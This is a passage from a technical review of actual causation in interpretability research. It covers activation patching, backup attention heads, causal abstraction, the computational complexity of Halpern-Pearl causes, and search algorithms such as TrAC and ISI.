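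Like the model of an agent's state features, a model with only pixels and a label can't represent preemption, because it has no variables between the inputs and the decision, which in a neural network are the variables inside the network.

### Patching an activation

The activation of a component, such as a single neuron, is the value it takes on a particular input. Activation patching replaces that value with the one from another input. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, explains it with a language model that has to continue "The manager" with "is" rather than "are":

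1. Run the model on "The managers" and save the component's activation.
2. Run it on "The manager" and record y, the score for "are" minus the score for "is".
3. Run it on "The manager" again, but overwrite the component with the saved activation. Everything after it is recomputed as usual.
4. Subtract the first y from the second. The difference is the component's indirect effect.

Suppose "is" normally leads by 3 points but by only 1 after the patch. Then y rises from −3 to −1, so the indirect effect is 2. The effect is indirect because it includes only the noun's influence through this component, while the rest of the network still processes "manager".

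This is a but-for test with a graded outcome. A common variant, called ablation, sets the component to zero or to its average. Researchers use both methods to find circuits, the parts of a network that together produce some behaviour.

### Missed causes and broken chains

Mueller argues that patching, as a but-for test, misses components that duplicate one another. If either of two neurons is enough to push a third close to its maximum, patching only one of them changes almost nothing, so a search that tests one component at a time finds neither. Mueller concedes that nobody had yet shown this kind of overdetermination in a large language model, where the effects of components are often additive.

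Preemption does occur, however, in the small language model GPT-2. Given "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", GPT-2 continues with "Mary". Three attention heads, components that move information between words, contribute much of the preference for "Mary" over "John". Yet Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) report in *Conditional Co-Ablation* that removing all three changes Mary's lead by only 0.28 from its original 2.57, because eight backup heads take over.

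Mueller's other objection is that C can depend on B, and B on A, without C depending on A, as with Billy's treatment in hospital. In Mueller's example, a boulder makes a hiker duck, and ducking saves the hiker's life, but the boulder didn't cause the survival. Similarly, a neuron can make no difference to the output even though it affects another neuron that does. In a chain from A through B to C, C is sure to depend on A if A can bring about every value of B and every path from A to C goes through B. Few neurons meet these conditions, because each has many inputs and the paths around it multiply with every layer.

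A circuit search that keeps only the components that change the output leaves out how the intermediate results came about, but one that keeps every local influence produces a graph too large to understand.

Mueller's case study is Pythia-70M, another small language model. Marks and colleagues had examined how it predicts "4" after a numbered list that has reached 3. Part of their circuit was a feature in layer 3 that promotes the next item in a sequence. (A feature here is a pattern of activation that a separate program extracts because it is easier to interpret than single neurons.) Nothing in the circuit led into this feature, so its origin was a mystery. Mueller ran the same search again with the feature's own activation as the outcome, and found a chain:

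- Features in the first layer respond to particular numbers.
- Features in the next layer respond to series of numbers in any order.
- Features in the layer after that respond to increasing series.

The new circuit suggested that the layer 3 feature deals mainly with numbers, and less with other sequences. It also contained features that respond to numbers inside citations, which may reflect the test data more than counting. Mueller labelled the features by hand and studied only one behaviour. Still, the case shows that studying a different outcome can reveal causes that are missed when only the final answer is studied. The new search didn't test whether those features caused the model to predict "4".

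### Changing components together

Testing every combination of components would find the duplicates, but no large network is small enough for that. Gong and colleagues offer a cheaper method for backups. Given a set S of primary components, they score every other component u by how much more it matters once S is gone:

score(u) = effect of removing u after S is removed − effect of removing u while S is present

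A backup scores high, an irrelevant component scores about zero, and a component that matters equally in both cases also scores zero. The number of runs grows only in proportion to the number of components, since each component needs two runs of its own.

In GPT-2, this ranked a known backup head above another head 94 per cent of the time, compared with 67 per cent for the best method that examined only the intact network. Removing other sets of three heads, chosen to do similar damage, did not help identify the backups. But on average, 44 per cent of the heads ranked at or above a known backup were not known backups.

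Gong and colleagues then removed the three primary heads while holding the backups they had found to their outputs from the intact run. This time Mary's lead fell sharply, which shows that the primary heads were a cause of the original answer. The frozen heads are a witness set, and the test is the same as removing Suzy's throw while Billy's rock still misses. Mueller describes such backups as causes that ablation misses, but under the HP definition a fully dormant backup isn't a cause of what the network did, just as Billy's throw isn't a cause of the bottle breaking. The backup does matter for predicting what the network would do if damaged or edited.

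The method requires already having the primary set, so it doesn't help with simultaneous duplicates, where neither shows up first. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) reduces that problem to two nodes, A and B, that both copy an input, and an output that is on if either node is on. A circuit with only A reproduces the output perfectly, as does a circuit with only B, and choosing the smallest circuit doesn't decide between them. Switching on one node while the input is off helps, because the output then comes on, which the circuit without that node fails to predict.

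Mueller likewise recommends activating inactive components as well as removing active ones. Activating a component takes little compute, but it shows only that the component can produce the output, without showing that it actually caused the output in a given case. Billy's throw, for example, would shatter the bottle if Suzy didn't throw, but it isn't the actual cause when Suzy's rock hits first.

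If a group of neurons is small enough, researchers can test every subset of it. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) tested all 4,096 subsets of each 12-neuron group it studied. The models answered two-step questions, such as who is the enemy of the main character of *The Lion King*. Patching in activations from the first step ("Who is the main character?") often changed the answer from Scar to Simba. The whole group was rarely necessary. For this question, the smallest subset that worked had 4 neurons in one model, 7 in another and 8 in a third.

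In 17 of the 28 cases where changing the full group of neurons changed the preferred answer, changing either of two subsets with no neuron in common was enough. This is closer to the reverse of the duplication Mueller described. If changing either subset is enough to lose the answer "Scar", then that answer depended on both, and each is a but-for cause. Because there are so many such causes, an explanation that names one group of neurons may be correct and still leave out others that are equally causes.

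Redundancy is probably more common in some tasks than in others. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that when the circuit for whether something is alive was removed from four models, the same search found no strong replacement.

### Matching a network to an algorithm

Causal abstraction takes another approach to both objections. Researchers propose an algorithm and test whether the network responds to interventions in the same way, rather than asking which components matter. In the verb example, the algorithm might set a variable P to 1 if the subject is plural, and choose "are" if P = 1. The hypothesis also needs an alignment, which specifies the activations that correspond to P.

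The test is an interchange intervention. One runs the algorithm on "The manager" but gives P the value it has for "The managers", and makes the matching swap in the network. The algorithm and the network should now both choose "are". According to *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, the algorithm is an abstraction of the network under an alignment if the two interventions in every such pair give the same output. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of pairs that match.

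An alignment can include all the copies of a variable, so that they change together, and the algorithm's intermediate variables show how a result is produced. But someone has to think of the algorithm first. The activations for one variable may also be spread across a whole layer, so a popular method learns a transformation of the layer's activations, usually a rotation, that puts each variable in its own coordinates.

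Whether a network matches an algorithm depends crucially on how flexible that transformation may be. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if the transformation is unrestricted, then under fairly mild assumptions any network that solves a task matches any algorithm for the task. One assumption is that every layer retains all the information about the input. A powerful enough transformation can then compute P from that information, even if the network never does.

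Sutter and colleagues also tried this on the task with Mary and John, using an algorithm with a variable for the order in which the names appear. With a flexible transformation, accuracy reached 100 per cent on language models with random weights, which can't do the task at all. With a linear transformation, a model with 410 million parameters came close to a perfect match only once it was fully trained. High accuracy means little unless the transformation is simple, and running the same analysis on an untrained network is a useful check. Sutter and colleagues don't think linear transformations are enough, though, since there is evidence that networks encode some concepts nonlinearly, and a linear transformation would miss these.

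### Are unnatural activations fair counterfactuals?

All of these tests put the network into states it might never reach by itself. The results correctly show how the network would respond in those states, but they may reveal little about how it normally works.

In Yavuz's experiment with questions about capital cities, setting 12 neurons to zero reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 27 per cent, while zeroing random neurons did almost nothing. But replacing the 12 neurons' activations with their values from other questions had almost no effect, because those values were far from zero and nearly the same for every question. The model therefore depended on a roughly constant signal from these neurons, and there was no evidence that they carried information about any particular city.

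More natural replacements can also mislead. *FlyHack* (2026) tests a model of the fly's visual system, which detects the direction of movement. It replaces all but a few connections with their average values for the same moving pattern. As few as four or five intact connections often seemed enough to detect the direction, but most of these sets contained no path from the eye to the output, and the information about direction came from the averages.

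Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, show that interventions commonly put networks into unnatural states. Suppose that two neurons' natural values lie within a circle of radius 1 centered on the origin. Taking the first neuron's value from the point (1, 0) and the second's from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle. Grant, Han and colleagues measured similar departures for three popular intervention methods on real language models.

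Such a departure is harmless for many purposes if nothing later in the network responds to it, but it can activate a hidden pathway that natural inputs never use. In a small network that Grant and colleagues constructed, inputs of class A activate one of two units, and inputs of class B activate none. Adding the average difference between the classes to an input of class B changes its label to A. For one of the two B inputs, however, the change comes through a third unit that is inactive for every natural input. The result could therefore be mistaken for evidence of how the network normally recognises class A.

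As a partial remedy, Grant and colleagues train the alignment with an added penalty that keeps patched activations close to natural ones that should have the same meaning. On a language model with 7 billion parameters, a small penalty reduced departures from natural activations without lowering interchange intervention accuracy. Grant and colleagues stress that smaller departures make hidden pathways less likely but don't rule them out. They also have no general method for telling harmful departures from harmless ones.

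Holding a witness set fixed can make this problem worse. When Gong and colleagues removed the primary heads and froze the backups, the backups kept the outputs they had when the primary heads were present. Ordinary text is unlikely to produce this combination, but the HP definition allows it, just as it allows Billy's accurate throw to miss an intact bottle.

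## Why are actual causes hard to compute?

Gong and colleagues removed three attention heads from GPT-2 while holding the backup heads fixed, and showed that those three heads caused the model's answer. They could do this because they already knew which three heads to remove. The smallest version of GPT-2 has 144 heads, so there are about 10¹⁸ ways to choose three to remove and eight to hold fixed. Someone who didn't know which heads to test would have to search through these combinations, and through sets of every other size.

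### Three options for every variable

Under the modified HP definition, an analyst can do one of three things with each variable other than the outcome: change it as part of the candidate cause, hold it at its actual value as part of the witness set, or let its equation determine it. With n such variables, all yes-or-no, that makes 3ⁿ combinations. The rock-throwing model has four variables besides the bottle, so there are 81 combinations, one of which shows that Suzy's throw was a cause.

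| Yes-or-no variables | Combinations | Time at 1,000 runs a second |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 81 | less than a tenth of a second |
| 15 | 14 million | 4 hours |
| 40 | 1.2 × 10¹⁹ | 385 million years |

A variable with d possible values can be set to any of d − 1 alternatives, held at its actual value, or left alone. That makes d + 1 options per variable, so the count becomes (d + 1)ⁿ. If each of the 15 variables has ten values, the time rises from four hours to about 130,000 years.

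An agent's trajectory quickly makes n large. If the agent's environment has ten yes-or-no state variables and a run lasts 100 steps, the unrolled model has 1,000 state variables and about 10⁴⁷⁷ combinations, not counting the agent's actions. Each further step multiplies the number of combinations by 3¹⁰, or about 59,000.

Many of these combinations are redundant. Holding a variable fixed matters only if it lies on a path from something the analyst changed to the outcome, because otherwise the variable would keep its value or would not affect the outcome. This reduces the number of combinations to check for candidates near the end of a run. But if the candidate is a feature of the first state, all 990 state variables in the later steps may lie between it and the outcome, which leaves up to 2⁹⁹⁰ witness sets for that candidate alone.

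It is impossible to check every value of a continuous variable. Halpern assumes that every variable has finitely many values, but a battery's charge can be any number between 0 and 100 per cent. Rounding to whole percentages leaves 101 values to check, but it may skip the only ones that would have changed the outcome. If the robot docks whenever its charge is below 20 per cent, one can tell from this rule which charges would have changed its decision, but neural networks rarely follow such a simple rule.

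### When is a large search a hard one?

A huge number of combinations doesn't prove that a problem is hard. The number of routes between two cities also grows exponentially with the size of the road network, yet a route planner finds the shortest one without trying them all. To find out whether causes allow a similar shortcut, theorists compare the problem with others whose difficulty they understand better. They sort yes-or-no problems into classes:

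- P contains the problems that some algorithm solves in polynomial time, meaning that the time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's size.
- NP contains the problems for which every "yes" has a short proof that a computer can check in polynomial time. An example is satisfiability: can some choice of true and false for a formula's variables make the formula true? Such a choice is itself the proof.
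- co-NP contains the problems for which every "no" has such a proof. An example is whether a formula is unsatisfiable, since one choice that makes it true is enough to refute the claim.

A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and one can quickly translate every other problem in the class into it. Satisfiability is NP-complete, so a polynomial-time algorithm for it would give one for every problem in NP. No such algorithm exists unless P equals NP.

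### How a logic puzzle becomes a question about causes

Halpern proves that deciding whether a single event is a cause under the modified definition is NP-complete. The problem is in NP because a witness set and an alternative value together form a short proof that the event is a cause, which can be checked by running the model once. Halpern shows that the problem is as hard as any in NP by translating satisfiability into it.

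Take any formula ψ with variables X1 to Xn, and build this model:

- X0 := U
- Xi := X0, for each i from 1 to n
- Y := X0 and ψ

In the context U = 0, every variable is 0. Is X0 = 0 a cause of Y = 0? To test this, set X0 to 1. Every other Xi then becomes 1 as well, unless it is in the witness set and stays at 0. Choosing a witness set is therefore the same as choosing which variables in the formula are true. For example, let ψ be "exactly one of X1 and X2 is true". With X0 set to 1, there are four possible witness sets:

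| Held at 0 | X1 | X2 | Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| neither | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| X1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| X2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| both | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Y becomes 1 in two of the rows, so X0 = 0 is a cause. The but-for test checks only the row with neither variable held, so it would have missed this cause. If no choice could make ψ true, Y would be 0 in every row and X0 = 0 wouldn't be a cause. A fast test for causes would therefore also be a fast test for satisfiability.

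The equations in this model are short, nothing is random, and the analyst knows the whole context. The difficulty comes entirely from choosing which variables to hold fixed, so it remains even when the analyst knows the system perfectly.

### Why minimality adds a second difficulty

When the candidate is a set of events, AC3 also requires that no smaller subset meets the other conditions. A single event passes automatically, because its only smaller subset is empty, and changing nothing leaves the outcome the same. But a set of 20 events has about a million smaller subsets, and ruling out each one requires showing that no choice of witness set and alternative values makes it meet those conditions.

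One successful run with a smaller part of a set refutes the claim that the set is minimal, so checking minimality is in co-NP. There may be no comparably short proof that a set is minimal. Halpern shows that the problem is co-NP-complete by adding a variable, Z, to the model above. Z also copies U, and the outcome becomes Y := X0 and ψ and not Z. Y can become 1 only if Z stays at 0, so any successful change must leave Z out. The full set of variables, including Z, therefore contains a successful smaller part if and only if ψ is satisfiable.

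A set of events is a cause only if it passes both tests, which puts the problem of deciding whether it is a cause in a class called DP. A problem is in DP if its answer is "yes" exactly when an NP problem and a co-NP problem both have the answer "yes". For example, to show that the largest group of mutual friends in a network has exactly ten people, one has to find a group of ten and show that there is no group of eleven. Halpern proves that deciding whether a set of events is a cause is DP-complete.

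Under the modified definition, deciding whether a single event is an actual cause is NP-complete in models with only yes-or-no variables. For sets of events the problem is DP-complete, even in those models, so it isn't in NP unless NP equals co-NP. Even so, researchers often describe the whole problem as NP-complete, as Caltais, Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and Stoelinga (2026) do for those models in *Actual causality in fault trees*.

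The difference matters when checking an explanation. Suppose a program attributes an agent's decision to 12 features of its state and supplies alternative values for them. One run can confirm that changing all 12 changes the decision, but not that all 12 belong in the explanation. Some may be irrelevant, like the sneeze that accompanied the dropped cigarette.

### The older versions are mostly harder

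The sufficiency condition in the 2001 and 2005 versions adds a nested check to the search. The analyst must find a witness set for which the outcome still occurs after every permitted reset of other variables to their actual values, much as a chess player looks for a move that wins whatever the opponent replies. Problems of this form make up the class Σ₂ᴾ, on the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, whose first level contains NP and co-NP.

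Aleksandrowicz, Chockler and colleagues worked out the results for the 2005 version in *The Computational Complexity of Structure-Based Causality* (2014), which also reports the results that Eiter and Lukasiewicz proved in 2002 for the 2001 version.

| Version | Is this event a cause? | Is this set of events a cause? |
|---|---|---|
| 2001 | NP-complete with yes-or-no variables, Σ₂ᴾ-complete in general | doesn't arise, since every cause is a single event |
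| 2005 | Σ₂ᴾ-complete | D₂ᴾ-complete |
| 2015 | NP-complete | DP-complete |

D₂ᴾ is the second-level counterpart of DP. A problem in D₂ᴾ combines a Σ₂ᴾ problem with the complement of a Σ₂ᴾ problem. Checking for an actual cause has this form, again because a cause must be minimal. Aleksandrowicz and colleagues introduced the class to describe the complexity of this check.

Eiter and Lukasiewicz found that the 2001 version doesn't need the search through resets when all variables are yes-or-no. The 2005 version still needs it, because its sufficiency condition must also hold when only some of the witness set takes its imagined values. This change improved the verdict on the prisoner's death, since loading a gun that was never fired no longer counts as a cause, but it also made causes harder to compute. The 2015 version drops the sufficiency condition, and Halpern counts the lower complexity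 as one of its advantages.

### Responsibility and blame

An algorithm can find a degree of responsibility with a few yes-or-no questions. Under the 2001 version, responsibility is 1/(k + 1), where k is the number of other variables that must change first. With 1,000 variables, the algorithm can ask whether k is at most 500, then whether it is at most 250 or at most 750, depending on the first answer, and so on. Each question halves the range, so about ten are enough.

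Chockler and colleagues, in their work on checking hardware and software designs, prove that this is essentially the best one can do in models with yes-or-no variables, because the problem is complete for FPᴺᴾ[log n]. This is the class of problems that a polynomial-time algorithm can solve if it also gets answers to a number of NP questions that grows logarithmically with the input's size. In general models, the questions come from Σ₂ᴾ instead. Aleksandrowicz and colleagues show that under the 2005 version, the questions come from Σ₂ᴾ for single events and from D₂ᴾ for sets, whatever values the variables can take.

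The complexity classes for blame are similar, except that the algorithm submits all its queries at once, so no query can depend on the answer to another.

Responsibility is much easier to compute if we ask only whether it is at least 1/k for some small fixed k. With 1,000 variables and k = 3, an algorithm has to try about 500,000 sets of up to two other variables for each candidate cause. Chockler and colleagues think that values of k such as 2 or 3 are probably the most interesting in practice, because engineers mainly want to know which parts of a design have too little or too much backup.

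The other restriction is to formulas in which each variable appears only once, for which they give a linear-time algorithm. The robot's rule, "battery low or raining", is such a formula. A rule like "battery low and dark, or battery low and raining" isn't, because the battery appears twice. Replacing the battery with two separate variables changes the answer. If all three conditions hold, the low battery is decisive and has a responsibility of 1, while each of its two copies has a responsibility of 1/2. Chockler and colleagues argue that the copies are the better model if they stand for components that can fail independently. But a robot's single battery can't be both low and full, and in most trajectories a state variable influences several others at the next step.

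### Fault trees

Engineers use fault trees to work out how failures of parts combine into the failure of a system. An OR gate in the tree fails if any of its inputs fails, and an AND gate fails only if all of them do. Caltais and colleagues use the example of a lock on a waterway in Utrecht, where members of the public watch an underwater camera online and ring a virtual doorbell when they see a fish waiting. The lock stays shut if the electricity fails, or if both the public and the lock operator fail to respond to the fish.

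For fault trees, Caltais and colleagues prove that one can check a candidate cause under the modified definition in time proportional to the square of the tree's size. Suppose that all three failures happened, and the candidate is the electricity failure together with the public's. Only three runs are necessary:

1. Undo both failures. The lock opens.
2. Undo only the electricity failure. The lock stays shut.
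3. Undo only the public's failure. The lock stays shut.

So the pair is a cause. No witness set is needed because a fault tree contains no "not", so undoing one failure never produces another. Holding other parts in their failed state could only help keep the lock shut. Minimality is also easy to check. If undoing part of a candidate opened the lock, undoing more of it would too, so it's enough to leave out one event at a time. A candidate with 20 events needs 21 runs instead of a million.

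A model without "not" can't represent preemption. Billy's rock hits the bottle only if Suzy's doesn't, and no fault tree can include that equation. Causes in fault trees are easy to compute under the modified definition partly because fault trees leave out the cases that made witness sets necessary.

Under the 2001 and 2005 versions, the problem remains NP-complete even for fault trees. (The proofs establish the fast algorithm for the 2015 version, although the paper's introduction attributes it to the 2005 version.) Showing that an event contributed to the system's failure along some path requires assuming that the other inputs to OR gates on that path are working and the other inputs to AND gates have failed. A part that feeds gates of both kinds would have to be working and broken at once, so one needs a path without such conflicts, and the number of paths can grow exponentially. Real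 trees seem to be easier than the worst case, since only 10 of 54 in a benchmark had any path on which an AND gate and an OR gate shared an input.

Finding all the causes is harder than checking one. Suppose a system has 20 pairs of parts and fails if both parts of any pair fail. If all 40 parts have failed, preventing the system's failure requires one working part in each pair. There are 2²⁰ ways to choose those parts, so the failure has about a million causes under the modified definition. Even if P equalled NP, no algorithm could list them quickly, because the list is so long. This matters for methods such as those in *Searching for Actual Causes* (2025), which aim to find the full set of causes.

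### Image explanations

Like a fault tree, ReX's model of an image needs no witness set, because covering one pixel doesn't change another. One run of the classifier shows whether a set of pixels is enough for the label. That run is all it takes to check a single-pixel explanation, but for a larger set the analyst must also show that no smaller set would be enough. Chockler and colleagues, who developed ReX, prove that this requirement makes checking an explanation co-NP-complete, and that computing a pixel's responsibility is FPᴺᴾ[log n]-complete.

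Leaving out one element at a time doesn't work as a shortcut here, because revealing more pixels can change a classifier's output in either direction, as in the ladybug photograph. Covering any one pixel of a set might change the label, even though covering half of the pixels would restore it.

The result applies to any model in which yes-or-no inputs directly determine an outcome, including models of an agent's state features. If the features can take more than two values, the analyst also has to find the right alternative values, which can be as hard as finding a witness set.

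### What do worst-case results mean in practice?

These theorems describe how computation time grows over all possible models. They don't show that any particular model is hard, and a model with 15 variables usually isn't. Satisfiability is also NP-complete, but programs can often solve it for very large formulas, and Caltais and colleagues note that researchers have used such programs to find causes under the modified definition. The theorems also concern exact answers. The number of times ReX runs the classifier grows only in proportion to the number of pixels, but its explanations may include unnecessary pixels.

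Analysts can also limit the size of the causes they look for. In the run with 1,000 yes-or-no state variables, a but-for test of each variable takes 1,000 reruns, testing every pair takes about 500,000, and testing every set of three takes about 166 million. This helps to explain why most methods for agents change one step or feature at a time. However, these methods miss the causes of outcomes that have several sufficient conditions. If four separate conditions would each have sent the robot home, changing three or fewer of them will not keep it out, unless the model has intermediate variables to hold fixed.

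A problem that is easy in theory can still be slow to solve in practice. The theorems assume a deterministic model that is quick to evaluate. If an agent takes a minute to finish a task, 1,000 but-for tests take about 17 hours. If its environment is random and each test needs 100 reruns for a reliable estimate, the same tests take about ten weeks.

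## How far can algorithms find or approximate actual causes?

Ten weeks of reruns would still test only one variable at a time, with nothing held fixed. To find causes that have backups, an algorithm has to search combinations of changed and held variables, and in practice it has to skip most of them. Exact methods skip only combinations that can't affect the result. Other methods use heuristics to choose which combinations to test, or sample them at random. The methods also differ in how much information about the system they require.

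| Method | What it needs | What it returns |
|---|---|---|
| Solver encodings | every equation, with yes-or-no variables only | one smallest cause |
| TrAC | every equation | all causes |
| Beam search | a simulator, and a measure of how close the outcome is to disappearing | some of the causes |
| ISI | a simulator and the causal graph | all causes, if it tries every option at each step |
| Probabilistic Causal Impact | a probabilistic causal model, and weights that the analyst chooses | a score for each variable |

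### Encoding the definition for a solver

According to *Searching for Actual Causes*, by Samuel Reyd and colleagues, Ibrahim, Rehwald and Pretschner translated the HP definition for satisfiability programs in 2019.

The rock-throwing case shows how such a translation can work. Suzy's throw caused the bottle to shatter if there are values for all the variables that meet three requirements:

- Suzy doesn't throw.
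- The bottle stays whole.
- Every other variable either follows its equation or keeps its actual value.

A solver testing Suzy's throw would find a solution in which Billy throws and neither rock hits. BH violates its equation in this solution, because Billy's rock should have hit, so BH is the witness set. There is no solution for Billy's throw, because the bottle stays whole only if Suzy's rock misses, and SH's equation and actual value both require a hit.

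In 2020, Ibrahim and Pretschner encoded the problem as an integer linear programme that minimises the size of the cause. A smallest cause automatically meets AC3, since any smaller set that worked would have been a better solution. Both encodings need all the equations and handle only yes-or-no variables. A single smallest cause is enough to show how someone could have prevented the outcome, but dividing responsibility usually requires finding the other causes too.

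### Working backward from the missing outcome

*Tracing Actual Causes with Counterfactual Witness Maps* (Woydt, Kersting and colleagues, 2026) presents TrAC, an algorithm that lists every actual cause. TrAC supposes that the outcome did not occur and uses the equations to work out which combinations of values would have prevented it. For the bottle to stay whole, both SH and BH must be 0. For SH to be 0, either Suzy doesn't throw or an intervention sets SH to 0. The algorithm continues back through the graph in the same way.

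TrAC also uses the graph to choose which sets of variables to test. It replaces the outcome with some or all of its direct inputs, and then keeps each of these or replaces it with its own inputs. In the rock-throwing model, four pairs of variables can save the bottle:

| Variables set by hand | Values that save the bottle | Changed | Held at its actual value |
|---|---|---|---|
| SH and BH | both 0 | SH | BH |
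| ST and BH | both 0 | ST | BH |
| SH and BT | both 0 | SH and BT | none |
| ST and BT | both 0 | ST and BT | none |

The first two rows give SH and ST as causes. TrAC tests small sets first and skips any larger set that contains a cause it has already found, so it discards the other two rows.

TrAC's backward pass finds the alternative values that would prevent the outcome, so TrAC doesn't have to try values one by one. In the worst case, the number of checks grows in proportion to 3ᵃ, where a is the number of modelled variables that can influence the outcome. This growth doesn't depend on how many values each variable has, but the sets of combinations TrAC builds could still become very large.

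Woydt and colleagues compared TrAC's running time with that of the solver encodings, beam search and ISI on random models with 3 to 15 yes-or-no variables. They conclude that TrAC is practical for graphs of up to 15 nodes. The graph for an agent with ten state variables exceeds that size at the second time step.

### Beam search

Reyd and colleagues developed methods for systems whose equations the analyst doesn't know but can simulate. Their basic algorithm adapts beam search, which keeps only a fixed number of the most promising options at each stage:

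1. Change each variable on its own and see whether the outcome disappears. If it does, record a cause.
2. Score the unsuccessful changes by how close they came, and keep the best few. The number kept is the beam size.
3. Extend each of these by one more variable, either changed or held at its actual value.
4. Test the results and repeat, skipping any combination that contains a cause already found.

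In the rock-throwing case, no single change saves the bottle. Suppose the beam size is 3 and the score is the number of variables equal to 1, with lower being better. The search drops making Billy's rock hit (BH = 1) and keeps the other three options. At the next stage, it finds that the bottle survives if Suzy doesn't throw and BH stays at 0.

The analyst has to supply the score, and a bad one can misdirect the search. Counting the variables equal to 1 works well when the equations consist mostly of "and" and "or". In an earlier simulation of a flock hitting an obstacle, Reyd and colleagues used the agents' distance from the obstacle's centre. A score that favoured changes that disturb the system as little as possible did worse than giving every option the same score. Such changes make good explanations, but a change with little effect is unlikely to be close to preventing the outcome.

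### Splitting the search along the causal graph

If the analyst also knows the causal graph, a method called Iterative Sub-Instance search, or ISI, can divide the problem into smaller ones:

1. Take only the direct inputs of the outcome. Try every way of changing some of them and holding the rest at their actual values.
2. Whenever this removes the outcome, replace one or more of the changed variables with their own direct inputs. Leave everything else as it was, whether changed or held.
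3. Search the new inputs in the same way, and continue until there are none left.
4. Discard any set that contains a smaller successful one.

In the bottle example, ISI begins with SH and BH and finds that changing SH stops the bottle from shattering if BH stays at 0. It then replaces SH with ST, keeps BH at 0, and identifies Suzy's throw as a cause. This took 4 runs of the model, compared with 33 for beam search with no limit on the beam size.

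ISI can work locally because each part of a model depends only on its inputs. If all those inputs have the values they would have under some intervention, the part behaves as it would under that intervention. But the exact version of ISI has to trace every successful combination of changes backward, including combinations with unnecessary changes, because some causes further back can be reached only through those combinations.

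The main test used Ibrahim and Pretschner's model of attackers trying to get a computer's master key. An attacker can steal the decrypted key, or get an encrypted key and a passphrase and decrypt it. Once one attacker has used either method, later attackers can't use the same one, so the model contains many cases of preemption. Reyd and colleagues used 20 contexts for each number of attackers.

| Attackers | Variables | Runs needed to find all causes | Time |
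|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25 | about 500 | 0.02 seconds |
| 5 | 58 | about 3,000 | 0.15 seconds |
| 10 | 113 | about 60,000 | 1.23 seconds |

Trying every combination in the largest model would take more than 10⁵³ runs. Even with five attackers, beam search alone scored more than 80 points below ISI on a 0-to-100 scale of how well the reported causes matched the true ones. When searching for one smallest cause, ISI with a small or medium beam was faster than the integer programme and always found a cause of the right size.

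However, this model suits ISI, whose running time can grow exponentially with the size of the largest cause. Each cause here involves only one or two attackers, regardless of how many the model includes. The 1.23-second result therefore doesn't show that ISI would be fast on most models with 113 variables.

### Which methods come with a guarantee?

The September 2026 version of *Searching for Actual Causes* proves that exact ISI finds all the actual causes and nothing else. Every set that ISI records meets AC1 and AC2, and the actual causes are exactly the recorded sets that contain no smaller recorded set. Woydt and colleagues, who published TrAC in November 2026, nevertheless call it the first algorithm with such a proof and write that the methods of Reyd and colleagues lack this guarantee.

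Woydt and colleagues may have worked from an earlier version. Their description is correct for beam search, and for ISI when it uses beam search at each step instead of trying every option, as it did in many of the tests with attackers.

The two proofs matter because they show that exact ISI and TrAC can skip combinations and still find all the causes and nothing else, just as trying every combination would. Exact ISI needs only the graph and a way to run interventions, while TrAC needs the equations.

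### When the graph is wrong

ISI's guarantee assumes a correct graph. Reyd and colleagues tested what happens when the graph is wrong, using 300 random models with 5 to 10 variables, each with two to four possible values. The models were small enough to find the true causes by exhaustive search. With the correct graph, exact ISI found the complete set of causes in every model. Beam search also did so when its beam size and number of stages were unlimited, but with a beam size of 8 and at most five stages, it found the complete set in only 63 per cent of models.

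They then gave exact ISI graphs with extra or missing arrows, while the models themselves stayed the same.

| Graph | Models fully solved | Median number of runs |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 100% | 938 |
| One extra input per variable | 100% | 1,256 |
| Two extra inputs per variable | 100% | 2,342 |
| Up to one input missing per variable | 40% | 256 |
| Up to two inputs missing per variable | 14% | 58 |

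An extra arrow only makes ISI search more than it needs to, but a missing arrow makes it miss the causes upstream of that arrow. The low number of runs in the last two rows is a warning sign, because ISI finishes quickly when missing arrows cut it off from most of the graph. A graph learned from an agent's recorded behaviour should therefore keep doubtful arrows if the aim is to find all the causes. CausalXRL's stricter setting, which removed a confusing loop from the MicroRTS graph, would be risky for this purpose.

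Even a correct graph doesn't always help. Reyd and colleagues also tested ISI on graphs arranged in layers, with arrows only from one layer to the next. An agent's unrolled run has a similar shape, with each time step as a layer. ISI needed more runs as these graphs became wider, longer or denser, and it sometimes did worse than beam search. The graphs in one set of tests had at most six layers and at most five variables per layer. An agent's run of 100 steps with ten state variables would be far longer and at least twice as wide.

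### Adaptive sampling

When outcomes depend partly on chance, all these searches need to test changes repeatedly. Testing every change the same number of times wastes most of the effort on changes whose effect is already obvious.

Reyd and colleagues instead adapted the LUCB (lower and upper confidence bounds) method. In the tests with attackers, it ran each change 30 times and calculated a range that probably contained the true rate of the outcome. If the range was clearly above or below a threshold of 65 per cent, it stopped testing. Otherwise it ran ten more tests and checked again. It used the same approach to decide which changes to keep in the beam. This reduced the number of runs by up to 37 per cent with little loss of accuracy.

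On the random models, the savings depended on the noise. Noise here is how often a variable took a value other than the one its equation gave. With an average budget of 200 runs per change, LUCB saved 67 per cent of the runs at 2 per cent noise, but only 15 per cent at 10 per cent noise. With a budget of 50 runs, it saved almost no runs.

The threshold mattered more than the sampling method. At 10 per cent noise, lowering it from 0.30 to 0.15 reduced the share of models solved from 70 to 37 per cent, and the algorithm cannot find the right threshold itself. The method also draws new noise for every rerun, as resampling a language model's step does, so it measures general tendencies.

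### Averaging over witness sets

A more radical way to avoid the search is to replace the HP requirement that some witness set reveals the dependence. In *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation*, Urbaniak, Witty and colleagues (2026) instead measure how often a randomly chosen witness set reveals it, which they call Probabilistic Causal Impact (PCI).

The analyst lists the suspected causes and the possible witnesses, and gives a weight to each combination of suspects to change and witnesses to hold. The analyst also chooses how likely each alternative value is. The program then repeats four steps:

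1. Draw the background conditions, a set C of suspects and a set T of witnesses.
2. Run the model with C and T at their actual values.
3. Run it again under the same background conditions, with T still held but C changed.
4. Count a success if the outcome occurs in the first run and not in the second.

The score of a variable X adds up the successes from all the sets that contain it:

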